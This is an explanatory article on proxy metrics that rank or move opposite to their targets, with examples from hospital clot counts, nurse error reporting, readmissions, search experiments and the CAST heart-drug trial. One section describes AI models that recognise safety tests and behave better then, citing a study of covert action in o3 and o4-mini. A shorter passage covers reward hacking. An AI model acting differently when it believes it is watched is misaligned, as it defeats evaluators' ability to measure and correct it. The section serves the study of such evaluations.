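# How proxy metrics can move opposite to the quantity they measure, and when such metrics can be repaired

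## What it means for a metric to point the wrong way

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a quantity that people measure in place of another, called the target, that is slow, costly or impossible to observe. Hospitals count blood clots to judge the safety of their care, schools use examination marks to judge teaching, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use automatic scores to judge how well a model writes. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop with 26 experts that an online platform typically wants to know how a change to its ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, but has to decide based on a week's clicks, likes and return visits.

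A metric is reversed in a given comparison if it moves or ranks opposite to its target, so that a person who trusts it will tend to pick the worse option. This is a worse fault than imprecision, since a rough proxy is often good enough. The comparison has to be specified because the same metric can be reversed among one set of things and sound among another. Checking for reversal requires a reference label, which is a direct judgement of the target that takes more time or effort to obtain, such as ratings by human readers or the result of a year-long experiment.

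Whether a metric points the wrong way also depends on which direction counts as better. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) studied measures of the distance between synthetic and real images. A smaller distance should mean better training data, so the raw correlation between distance and quality should be negative, and they flipped the sign of every correlation before reporting it. Many apparent reversals probably occur because someone forgot this step.

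A metric can reverse in three ways. In a reversal between units, the better hospital or AI system gets the worse score. In a reversal under intervention, an action raises the proxy but lowers the target. In a reversal under optimisation, the proxy and target rise together at first, but as someone pushes harder on the proxy, further gains in it eventually lower the target. Evidence about one form does not show whether the others occur.

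### Pairwise accuracy, and faults that are not reversal

The simplest test for reversal between units is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs of systems for which the proxy and the reference label rank the same system higher. A perfect proxy scores 100%, random guessing scores about 50%, and a proxy that reliably scores below 50% is reversed.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, ran this test on 16 systems that summarise news articles. Their reference label was a human rating of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary keeps to what the article supports. Two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, ordered 79% and 80% of all pairs of systems correctly. They then kept only the systems that, like the best of the day, were highly faithful and rephrased the article instead of copying it. Within that group, both metrics ordered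 38% of pairs correctly.

The likely reason is that both metrics track copying. Their scores correlate at 0.59 and 0.76 with the length of the passages copied from the article, but at only 0.36 and 0.38 with the human ratings. Across all 16 systems, copying correlates with faithfulness, so a metric that tracks copying does well. Among systems that hardly copy, such a metric has little to measure, and the length of copied passages, used by itself as a metric, drops from 81% to 40%. "Reversed" may be too strong a word, because this group is a subset of the 16 systems and contains few pairs. Durmus and colleagues conclude only that the metrics rank these systems poorly.

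A weak metric is one whose correlation with the target is close to zero. In the same paper, DialogRPT, a score for chatbot replies trained on Reddit feedback, correlates with human judgement at -0.03, 0.12 and 0.03 on three datasets. The first value is too close to zero for its minus sign to indicate a reversal. A weak metric ranks pairs about as accurately as a coin toss. A metric that is wrong on 62% of pairs does damage, but it also contains information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could reverse the ranking and be right on 62% of pairs for as long as the reversal lasted.

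Noise is a separate problem from reversal. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, defines the reliability of a measured effect as the share of its variance across experiments that reflects true differences and not sampling error. In an archive of 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, the slow target metric had a reliability of 0.104, so nearly nine tenths of the variance in its measured effects was sampling error. If the errors in proxy and target are independent, they weaken the correlation but do not change its sign. At Zalando the errors are related, because both effects are estimated from the same customers. Shared errors can produce a correlation even where no treatment has any effect, and depending on their sign they can make a poor proxy look sound or a sound one look reversed. Provenzano avoids this problem by estimating the two effects on separate halves of the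 customers. Larger experiments reduce both kinds of error, but they do not correct a metric that really is reversed and only estimate its misleading effect more precisely.

A saturated metric can no longer distinguish the systems being compared, often because they all score near the top of the scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation produces near-ties, so chance or a small change in procedure can decide the ranking.

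### When the covariance turns negative

A simple model shows what it takes to reverse a metric between units. Suppose the proxy M depends on the target Y, on some other influence D, and on noise unrelated to Y:

M = aY + bD + noise, with a above 0.

The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For this proxy it works out as

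cov(M, Y) = a var(Y) + b cov(D, Y),

where var(Y) is the variance of the target. The noise has dropped out because it is unrelated to Y, so noise of that sort cannot reverse a metric by itself. The covariance is negative when b cov(D, Y) is below -a var(Y).

An example with four imaginary surgeons illustrates the condition. The target, Y, is a surgeon's skill, and the proxy, M, is the number of patients per hundred who survive. Survival also depends on D, how ill the patients are on arrival. Each point of skill adds one survivor per hundred patients, and each point of severity reduces the number of survivors by three, so that M = 95 + Y - 3D. Referring doctors generally send sicker patients to better surgeons.

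| Surgeon | Skill (Y) | Severity of cases (D) | Survivors per 100 (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 93 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 88 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 92 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 87 |

Here var(Y) is 1.25 and cov(D, Y) is 1, so the covariance of survival and skill is 1.25 - 3 = -1.75. The least skilled surgeon has the best record and the most skilled has the worst. Of the six pairs of surgeons, survival orders only B and C correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 17%. If each point of severity meant one fewer survivor instead of three, the covariance would be 1.25 - 1 = 0.25, and survival would be a poor guide to skill but would no longer point the wrong way.

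Dividing the condition by var(Y) makes it easier to reason with. The ratio cov(D, Y)/var(Y) is how much D tends to rise when Y rises by one. Among these surgeons, an extra point of skill comes with 0.8 extra points of severity. The added severity results in the loss of 2.4 more patients, while the added skill saves only one.

In the example, skill does save lives, and a is positive throughout. The reversal comes from how patients reach surgeons, not from a flaw in survival as a measurement. If the hospital assigned patients at random, cov(D, Y) would be zero on average and survival would point the right way again. The direction of a metric therefore depends on both the metric and the population.

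Nam and colleagues may have found a real instance. They trained an object detector on each of about 20 candidate image sets and compared the detectors' accuracy with each distance measure's ranking of the sets. For one measure (the Wasserstein distance on features from a vision model called DINO), the rank correlation with accuracy was +0.88 on aerial drone images and -0.39 on everyday photographs. For another, it was +0.36 on the photographs and -0.48 on the drone images. With so few candidates, however, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so -0.39 falls short and -0.48 only just passes. The evidence that the first measure stopped agreeing with accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

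### Actions that move proxy and target apart

The surgeon example compares surgeons with one another, and nobody in it did anything to change the survival rate. Intervening raises a separate issue, as two experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show. Kohavi (2012) describes one in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue rose too. In a later experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users worked harder at rephrasing their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An increase in queries can therefore mean that a search engine has become more useful or less useful, depending on what caused the increase.

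People usually trust such a metric because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both the proxy and the target and so distorts their association. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, and American Scientist's *What Everyone Should Know About Statistical Correlation* suggests that affluence may explain both. On an online platform, free time is a confounder because people who have a lot of it use the service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year.

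Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, write this down as a pair of linear equations. Leaving out the constants, they are

S = (effect of the treatment) + γU + noise

Y = βS + δU + noise,

where S is the short-term metric, Y the long-term outcome and U the unmeasured confounder. Among users who received the same treatment, the covariance of S and Y is β var(S) + γδ var(U). Across treatments U plays no part, because random assignment balances it between the groups, and a treatment's effect on Y is simply β times its effect on S. Now let S be clicks and Y be loyalty, and put in β = -0.5, γ = δ = 1, var(U) = 1 and var(S) = 1.5. The covariance across users is then -0.75 + 1 = +0.25. Users who click more are more loyal, and yet every treatment that raises clicks lowers loyalty. Clickbait is the standard example. The metric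 is sound for comparing users and reversed for choosing between treatments.

The evidence suggests that proxies don't point the wrong way very often. Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies at Zalando by how closely each one correlates with the target across customers, and again by how closely its treatment effects agree with the target's. The two rankings matched fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely differ in sign, and thought that published work overstates the problem because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of experiments. Much of this evidence compares early and late readings of the same metric, which is an easier test than comparing a proxy with a different metric.

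The experts did name exceptions, including changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years it was less active. In medicine this pattern is called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an indicator associated with good health but still harms the patient.

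For interventions, the counterpart of pairwise accuracy is what Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, calls directional accuracy, the share of experiments in which the effects on the proxy and the outcome have the same sign. It can differ sharply from correlation. One proxy in Amudala's tests had a slightly positive correlation with the outcome, about 0.16, but a directional accuracy of zero across 50 experiments. This can happen because correlation measures each effect relative to the average effect, whereas launch decisions depend on whether the effect is above or below zero. The example is weak evidence about real platforms. Amudala made the 50 experiments by dividing up a single advertising trial, so they are close to being one experiment repeated. The proxy is also named after a rate at which videos stall, for which lower would normally be better.

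### Pressure on the proxy

Optimisation is repeated intervention, with each step chosen using the proxy. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, covers two outcomes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) distinguishes cases where the correlation only weakens under pressure from cases where, past some threshold, more optimisation makes the true objective worse. Only the second kind are reversals. A programmer told to raise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, will probably start with useful tests. Once those run out, the easiest way to raise coverage further is to write tests that run the code but check nothing.

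Optimisation pressure changes the set of options being compared, and with it the relation between D and Y in the covariance condition, so a correlation measured beforehand describes only the old set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation in a reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. As the paper also notes, not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation; the outcome depends on which options are available.

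### Why a chain of good correlations proves little

People often validate a proxy at second hand. An automatic score M correlates with human ratings X, human ratings correlate with real quality Y, and so, the reasoning goes, the score must correlate with quality. This does not follow. If M correlates with X at r1 and X with Y at r2, both positive, the correlation of M and Y can be as low as

r1 r2 - √((1 - r1²)(1 - r2²)).

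If both correlations are 0.6, the lowest possible correlation between M and Y is 0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28. We can picture each quantity as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. Two such angles laid end to end make about 106 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is negative because it is more than 90 degrees. M is guaranteed to correlate positively with Y only if r1² + r2² exceeds 1. For two equal correlations, that means more than 0.71 each, well above what evaluation work usually reports. DAE correlates with human ratings at 0.38. Even if those ratings correlated with true faithfulness at 0.9, the squares would sum to only 0.95, so DAE could still correlate slightly negatively with true faithfulness.

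Moore (2006), in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, found the pattern in a random sample of 100 films from a guide by the critic Leonard Maltin. Newer films are longer (a correlation of 0.51) and longer films have higher ratings (0.32), but newer films do not have higher ratings (-0.15, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size). The squares of the first two correlations sum to 0.36, so those two correlations alone allow the third to lie anywhere from -0.65 to 0.98.

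Film length is a natural example of a mediator, a factor through which one quantity affects another. If films grew longer over the decades and Maltin likes long films, then part of the effect of a film's year on its rating runs through its length. Moore found a correlation between year and rating of -0.52 among films under 90 minutes and -0.28 among longer ones. Both are more negative than the overall figure because holding length fixed removes the advantage that newer films got from being longer. This is the right way to compare two films of equal length, but not to find out whether newer films rate lower, since their extra length is part of what changed. Adjusting for a confounder helps uncover an effect, but adjusting for a mediator such as length removes part of it.

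A treatment can raise a proxy that is positively associated with the outcome and still lower the outcome, even when it affects the outcome only through the proxy. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014) show this with a counterexample in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*. In everyday terms, the treatment could be a revision course after which every pupil gets a middling grade of 1. Without the course, 30% of pupils get the top grade of 2 and the rest get 0. The course raises the average grade from 0.6 to 1, and higher grades go with admission to a university that takes only pupils with the top grade, yet the course cuts admissions from 30% to none. Jiang and colleagues prove that the positive sign does carry over to the outcome if the expected outcome rises in a straight line with the proxy, or if the treatment shifts the proxy's whole distribution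 upwards and the expected outcome never falls as the proxy rises.

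## Event counts that rise when detection improves

Many safety metrics count things that went wrong, such as blood clots, drug errors or attempts by a language model to deceive its user. An event is counted only if somebody notices and records it, so the total depends on how hard people look as well as on how often things go wrong. A careful hospital that looks hard for harm can report more of it than a careless one.

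Let t be the true rate of an event and p the probability that an event, once it has happened, ends up in the record. Then

observed rate = t × p.

Suppose that 2% of surgical patients at hospital A develop a blood clot and the staff find 90% of the clots. Hospital A reports a rate of 1.8%. At hospital B, 3% of patients develop a clot but the staff find only 40% of the clots, so hospital B reports 1.2%. Hospital A looks less safe than hospital B even though a smaller share of its patients develop clots.

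In general, if A has the lower true rate, it still reports the higher one whenever tA pA is greater than tB pB. Dividing both sides by tA pB gives

pA / pB > tB / tA.

The order reverses when the ratio of A's detection rate to B's is larger than the ratio of B's true clot rate to A's. In the example, these ratios are 2.25 and 1.5. If hospital B found 60% of its clots, both hospitals would report 1.8%, and above 60% the order would be correct again. Hospitals with equal detection rates are ranked correctly even if those rates are low. Since a hospital can find at most all of its clots, high detection at B limits how large a difference in true rates can be reversed. If B finds at least 80%, A can look worse only if B's true rate is less than 1.25 times A's. For a larger group of hospitals, taking logarithms turns the product of true rate and detection rate into a sum, and the covariance condition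 from the surgeon example applies with detection in place of severity.

If a share f of the patients without a clot are wrongly diagnosed with one, the observed rate becomes tp + (1 - t)f. Because nearly all patients have no clot, even a small f can raise the rate substantially. At f = 1%, hospital A's observed rate rises from 1.8% to almost 2.8%. Searching more thoroughly for clots often raises both p and f.

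### Blood clots after surgery

Venous thromboembolism is a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, that may travel to the lungs and kill. Many clots cause no symptoms, so doctors find them only if they order a scan. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the protocol for a study in intensive care, cites research on trauma patients who had weekly scans. Nobody had suspected 86% of the clots found, so scanning the same patients only on suspicion would have found about one clot in seven.

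The official US count of these clots is Patient Safety Indicator 12 (PSI-12), which software compiles from the diagnosis codes on hospital records. A federal research agency released the Patient Safety Indicators in 2003 to help hospitals screen for problems. According to *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care* (2019), the government later included PSI-12 in a composite score, PSI-90, that affects how much hospitals are paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

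Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, tested whether a hospital's count of blood clots reflects the quality of its care or how hard it looks for clots. They used public quality data and hospital characteristics for 2,838 hospitals, and Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals, covering 11 major operations. They reasoned that if searching distorts the count, three patterns should appear. Hospitals that give preventive treatment more consistently would not record fewer clots. Hospitals with more outward signs of quality would give more preventive treatment but record more clots. Hospitals that order more scans would also record more clots.

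All three patterns appeared. Hospitals that gave preventive treatment more consistently recorded slightly more clots, although differences in treatment accounted for only about 4% of the variation in clot rates. The other two comparisons divide hospitals into quarters and adjust clot rates for patients' risk.

| Hospitals ranked by | Quantity | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
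| Structural quality score | Adherence to preventive treatment | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Structural quality score | Clots per 1,000 discharges | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Use of imaging | Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Use of imaging | Clots per 1,000 discharges | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The second row comes closest to a reversal, since the hospitals with the best quality scores recorded a third more clots than those with the worst. But that score is itself a proxy, based on a hospital's size and its number of accreditations and quality initiatives, and a large hospital with many accreditations may not be safe. The gap in preventive treatment is only 2.2 percentage points, too small to make much difference to the true rates. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the count rises with scanning than that it ranks hospitals backwards.

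The link with scanning could also arise because doctors order scans when they suspect a clot, so hospitals whose patients have more clots order more scans. If that were the only reason for the extra scans, the number of clots found per scan should stay about the same. But dividing the averages in the table gives roughly 16 clots per 100 scans in the lowest quarter and 8 in the highest, which suggests that the heavy users also scan patients with weaker signs of a clot. In *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging*, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014) looked for what drives scanning at 2,820 hospitals and found mainly teaching status, the ratio of trainee doctors to beds, the malpractice climate and the local market. They concluded that non-clinical factors predominate, though teaching hospitals may also treat sicker patients.

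Critics objected that billing claims are a poor record of who had a clot and how ill the patients were. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) responded in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* with clinical data from 208 hospitals in a surgical quality programme. The adjusted clot rate within 30 days of surgery still rose with imaging, from 1.13% in the quarter of hospitals that used imaging least to 1.92% in the quarter that used it most. No other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate. The highest rate was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 2.7 times in the claims data. Claims may have exaggerated the effect, or hospitals in a quality programme may be more alike.

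### How much of the difference is detection?

Comparing patients scanned on different schedules gives a more direct view of p. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) pooled six cohorts of patients with severe head injuries. Among patients given drugs to prevent clots, 5.5% had a recorded clot in the four cohorts where doctors scanned only for a clinical reason, compared with 15.1% in a cohort that scanned everyone about a week after admission and 20.7% in one that scanned everyone twice a week. Mohan and colleagues regard the variation as a measurement artefact. That probably overstates what six cohorts can show, because each of the two higher figures comes from a single cohort, one of which had just 64 patients, and the cohorts also differ in country and in the patients' other injuries. Still, an almost fourfold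 range is wide enough to reverse the ranking of two hospitals.

Finding more clots does not necessarily mean better care, however. Mohan and colleagues cite evidence that routine scanning finds more clots in the legs without reducing the number that reach the lungs. Ju and colleagues suggest that a high clot rate may be a sign of vigilant, high-quality care, but a hospital that scans heavily might only be finding clots that would have dissolved unnoticed. Its high count would then still mislead patients, but its care would be no better than that of hospitals with lower counts.

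*Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015), a study by Carla Holcomb and colleagues of 25,975 surgical patients at 79 Veterans Affairs hospitals, strengthens this doubt. Hospitals that scanned more recorded more clots among inpatients, but the correlation was 0.33, so scanning accounted for only about 11% of the variation. The correlation between scanning and clots from discharge to the thirtieth day after surgery was 0.03, though it should have been negative if scanning caught dangerous clots early.

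Holcomb and colleagues also found that hospitals with more clots among inpatients had more clots after discharge. Detection alone does not easily explain this, because hospitals that scanned their inpatients heavily did not scan significantly more after discharge. The link therefore suggests that some hospitals' patients really do develop more clots. The researchers concluded, according to Healio's *Hospital VTE surveillance fails to decrease rates after discharge* (2015), that patients' risk factors probably contribute and that heavy scanning may be partly a response to riskier patients. The evidence is limited, with only 114 clots after discharge across 79 hospitals and a link at the very edge of statistical significance, and most of the patients were older men. Scanning could also raise the count while clots prompt more scanning, and the two effects together would fit all of these studies.

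*Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2015) examines how many hospitals end up in the wrong quality category as a result. *Impact of Measurement Error and Differential Misclassification* (Etzioni, Elliot and colleagues), written for a conference in November 2026, uses a simulation to estimate this for the whole PSI-90 composite. The simulated hospitals had true complication rates of 0.66, 1 or 1.5 times the national figure. Their records included 70% to 90% of actual complications, and 75% to 95% of the complications they recorded were real. A hospital with the lowest true rate had a 64.8% chance of being identified as excellent if its records missed many complications and contained few false ones, but no chance if they included 90% of complications and contained many false ones.

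A rough calculation from the same settings shows how far the order can shift. The reported rate is about the true rate times the share of events caught, divided by the share of entries that are real. The best hospital, with the least favourable records, reports 0.66 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.79. An average hospital with the most favourable records reports 0.74 and looks slightly better, while a poor hospital with equally favourable records reports 1.11 and still looks worse. The reversal depends on false entries as well as detection, because differences in detection alone change the reported rates by a factor of only 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and the average hospital's true rate is 1.52 times the best hospital's.

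### What became of the official count

Edwin Livingston, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, which published the work of Bilimoria and colleagues, wrote in an accompanying editorial that public reporting of clot rates should be "reconsidered or curtailed", according to MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality of care*. He gave a different reason, that few hospitals treat enough patients to show any effect of preventive treatment. Bilimoria and colleagues worried more that doctors would respond by ordering fewer scans, or by giving blood-thinning drugs to patients at low risk and so causing dangerous bleeding, as *What do you do when evidence changes?* recounts. Hospitals have an incentive to scan less because, in the detection model, halving p is cheaper than halving t and lowers the observed rate by exactly as much.

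The count is nevertheless still in use. An April 2026 list of measures by Medisolv, a company that helps hospitals report their quality data, includes PSI-90 in the federal programme that takes 1% of Medicare payments from the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. The final rule for the 2027 fiscal year does not change that programme, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. From the 2030 payment year, CMS will add a new count of clots after surgery, based on electronic patient records, and drop two measures of whether patients received preventive treatment. The new count belongs to a programme that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report data, not for reporting a bad rate.

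The designers of the new count tried to make it less sensitive to searching. The specification on the website of the eCQI Resource Center, a federal library of electronic quality measures, leaves out clots confined to the calf and single small clots at the edge of the lung. Calf clots often dissolve on their own, and the small lung clots are more likely to be false alarms. Extra scanning would tend to add these findings, so excluding them should narrow the differences in p between hospitals, but it won't remove those differences. A clot that arises during the original stay counts only if the hospital performed a scan, so a hospital that never scanned during the original stay could record a clot only if the patient came back with one within 30 days. The formula that adjusts for patients' risk includes age, cancer and eight other factors, but not how much the hospital scans.

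### Nurses who report their mistakes

An event can enter the record through scanning or because the person who made a mistake admits it. In the second case, p depends on how managers treat people who admit mistakes. In 1996 Amy Edmondson published *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses thought more highly of their manager's leadership and of relations within the team had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors.

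Edmondson suspected that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed and interviewed staff in the units. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Nurses in some units saw errors as a normal part of complicated work and as something everyone could learn from, while nurses in others expected to be blamed.

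This is better evidence of a reversal than the clot data in one respect. In Edmondson's explanation, good leadership itself raises p, so detection and quality rise together. In the clot studies, scanning is only loosely linked to good care, because it also depends on factors such as the malpractice climate that have little to do with quality. However, the true error rates in Edmondson's eight units are unknown. If the well-led units treated patients who needed more drugs, they might have made more errors as well as reporting a larger share of them. Eight units are also too few to estimate how common the pattern is. The study does establish that a low number of reported errors is poor evidence of safe work unless one also knows how freely people report.

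### Patients who die before they can return

A patient can also become unable to have the event being counted. Hospitals in the United States lose money if too many patients return within 30 days of discharge, because the policy assumes that good care and planning keep people at home. But a patient who has died cannot be readmitted. Krumholz and colleagues (2013) compared readmission rates with death rates at 4,767 hospitals that treated Medicare patients for heart failure, and found a correlation of -0.17. Hospitals with lower death rates tended, very slightly, to have higher readmission rates.

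Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients with heart failure. The weaker hospital discharges 850 alive and readmits 204 of them, or 24%. The better hospital discharges 900 alive because it saves 50 people who would have died at the weaker one. Care after discharge is equally good at both hospitals, so the better one also readmits 204 of the other 850 it discharges. The 50 extra survivors are very frail and half of them return, which raises its readmissions to 229 of 900, or 25.4%, a worse score than the weaker hospital's.

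The effect is small, as it is in the real data. A correlation of -0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation. If the rates follow roughly a bell curve, ranking hospitals by low readmission would agree with ranking them by low mortality on about 45% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. For heart attacks and pneumonia, Krumholz and colleagues found correlations close to zero. Deaths probably don't explain all of the heart-failure result either, because a hospital that readmits patients readily may save some of them by doing so. The readmission rate is therefore a weak guide to survival, with a slight tendency to point in the wrong direction. It may still reflect other parts of care, such as how well a hospital prepares patients to go home.

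### AI models that recognise a test

Researchers test the safety of AI models by placing them in staged situations, for example one in which a model could reach its goal by lying, and counting how often they misbehave. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves in situations that it takes to be real, and w the share of tests that it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

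measured rate = r × (1 - w),

which is the detection model again with 1 - w in the place of p. Suppose model 1 would misbehave 2% of the time and recognises 20% of tests, while model 2 would misbehave 4% of the time and recognises 80%. The test records 1.6% for model 1 and 0.8% for model 2, and the more dangerous model looks twice as safe.

This is in one way worse than the hospital case, where a better scan would have found a clot that the staff missed. Misconduct that a model refrains from during a test is not in the transcripts, so reading them more closely will not find it.

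OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published the most direct study of this, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions here include secretly breaking rules and deliberately withholding or distorting information. Across 26 tests that differed from the training material, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

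The models often wrote in their reasoning traces, the text they produce before answering, that the situation might be a test. To find out whether this awareness affected their behaviour, the researchers manipulated it. Making the models aware of being tested reduced covert action, and making them unaware increased it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognition of the tests produced part of the improvement.

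By the formula, for the true rate to have stayed at 13% while the measured rate fell to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests and behave perfectly in all of those, even if the untrained model had recognised none. The required recognition rate would be 94% if training had halved the true rate, and 69% if training had cut it to a tenth. Training therefore probably did reduce misconduct, but the size of the reduction depends on the recognition rate, which can be only partly measured from reasoning traces because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

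The study showed that recognising tests can lower a model's measured rate of misconduct while its behaviour outside tests stays the same. This is not a reversal, which would require the trained model to misbehave more than the untrained one in real use, and the study did not count misconduct in real use. It is not known whether this effect has put any published ranking of models in the wrong order. The risk is greatest when one model recognises many more tests than another.

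### Equal detection, adjustment and preventable events

The condition for reversal suggests that the most dependable repair is to make pA and pB equal. The observed rates then fall in the same order as the true rates, however low p is. Clinical trials achieve this by scanning every participant on the same schedule. Doing so for every surgical patient in the country would be expensive and, according to the evidence Mohan and colleagues cite, would do the patients little good. A cheaper version is to scan a random sample at each hospital on a common schedule and use the result as a reference label. Each hospital would still need a sample of about 3,800 patients to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2% from one of 3% at the usual level of significance.

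Where equal effort is impractical, analysts can try to adjust for unequal effort. If they have a good estimate of p, the fraction of events detected, they can divide the reported rate by it. Dividing 1.8% by 0.9 and 1.2% by 0.4 gives the true rates of 2% and 3%. Usually nobody knows p, and analysts have only the number of scans. Dividing clots by scans overcorrects, because each additional scan goes to a patient less likely to have a clot. In the data from Bilimoria and colleagues, it would make the hospitals that scan most look twice as safe as those that scan least.

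A less drastic repair is to compare only hospitals that scan at similar rates, or to remove the effect of scanning by regression. But if doctors at some hospitals scan more because their patients have more clots, as the Veterans Affairs results suggest, the adjustment removes part of the true difference along with the error. It works best for differences in scanning that are unrelated to patients, such as those caused by fear of lawsuits.

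The third repair is to count only events that better care would have prevented. *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care* reports a review of all 154 clots that PSI-12 flagged at one institution over two years. The patient's preventive treatment had fallen short of the guidelines in only 17 cases (11%). Four of the clots had formed before the operation. Counting only the 17 would come much closer to measuring what the hospital could have done differently, although a count that small will vary by about a quarter from chance alone.

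Counting only preventable clots does not equalise detection, because a hospital that never scans will not find those either. The share of detected clots that were preventable is more robust to differences in detection. If a hospital is as likely to find a preventable clot as any other, the probability of detection cancels out of the ratio, leaving the true share. However, a hospital with many clots of both kinds can have the same share as one with few. The share can therefore show whether staff gave the right preventive treatment, but not how safe patients were.

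For AI tests, equal detection means that each model is equally likely to mistake the tests for real use, preferably because none can tell the difference. Discarding the runs in which the reasoning trace mentions a test still leaves those in which the model recognised the test without saying so. It also changes the mix of tests, because it removes the most artificial ones first and may remove them more often for one model than for another. Altering a model's belief that it is being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did, is more informative because it gives an estimate of how much that belief lowers the count.

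## Interventions that improve the indicator and worsen the outcome

An intervention can improve an accurately measured metric and still worsen the outcome it stands for. In a well-known medical case, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), US researchers tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats on people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took either of two of them died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

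### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and afterwards the ventricles, its main pumping chambers, sometimes contract too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless somebody restores the rhythm within minutes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* puts mortality in the year after recovery from a heart attack at 8% to 15%, with about half of the deaths sudden. Patients with extra beats were at higher risk, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Doctors could also count the beats on a portable recorder long before they could compare death rates.

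There was little direct evidence that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. Beta-blockers reduced deaths, but they also affect the heart in other ways. Trials of other drugs against irregular beats had shown no significant benefit, though most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats. A pilot study of 500 patients showed that a large trial was feasible but could not show whether the drugs saved lives.

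Enrolment in the full trial began in June 1987. Patients had to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. To qualify, a patient had to tolerate a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description from the government institute that sponsored the trial. The researchers then randomly assigned the patient to active treatment or placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because it admitted only patients in whom a drug had already improved the indicator.

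By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. At one year, 95% of patients on placebo and 90% of those on the drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Moricizine continued in a second trial, which also ended early. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports that patients starting the drug had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and that a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

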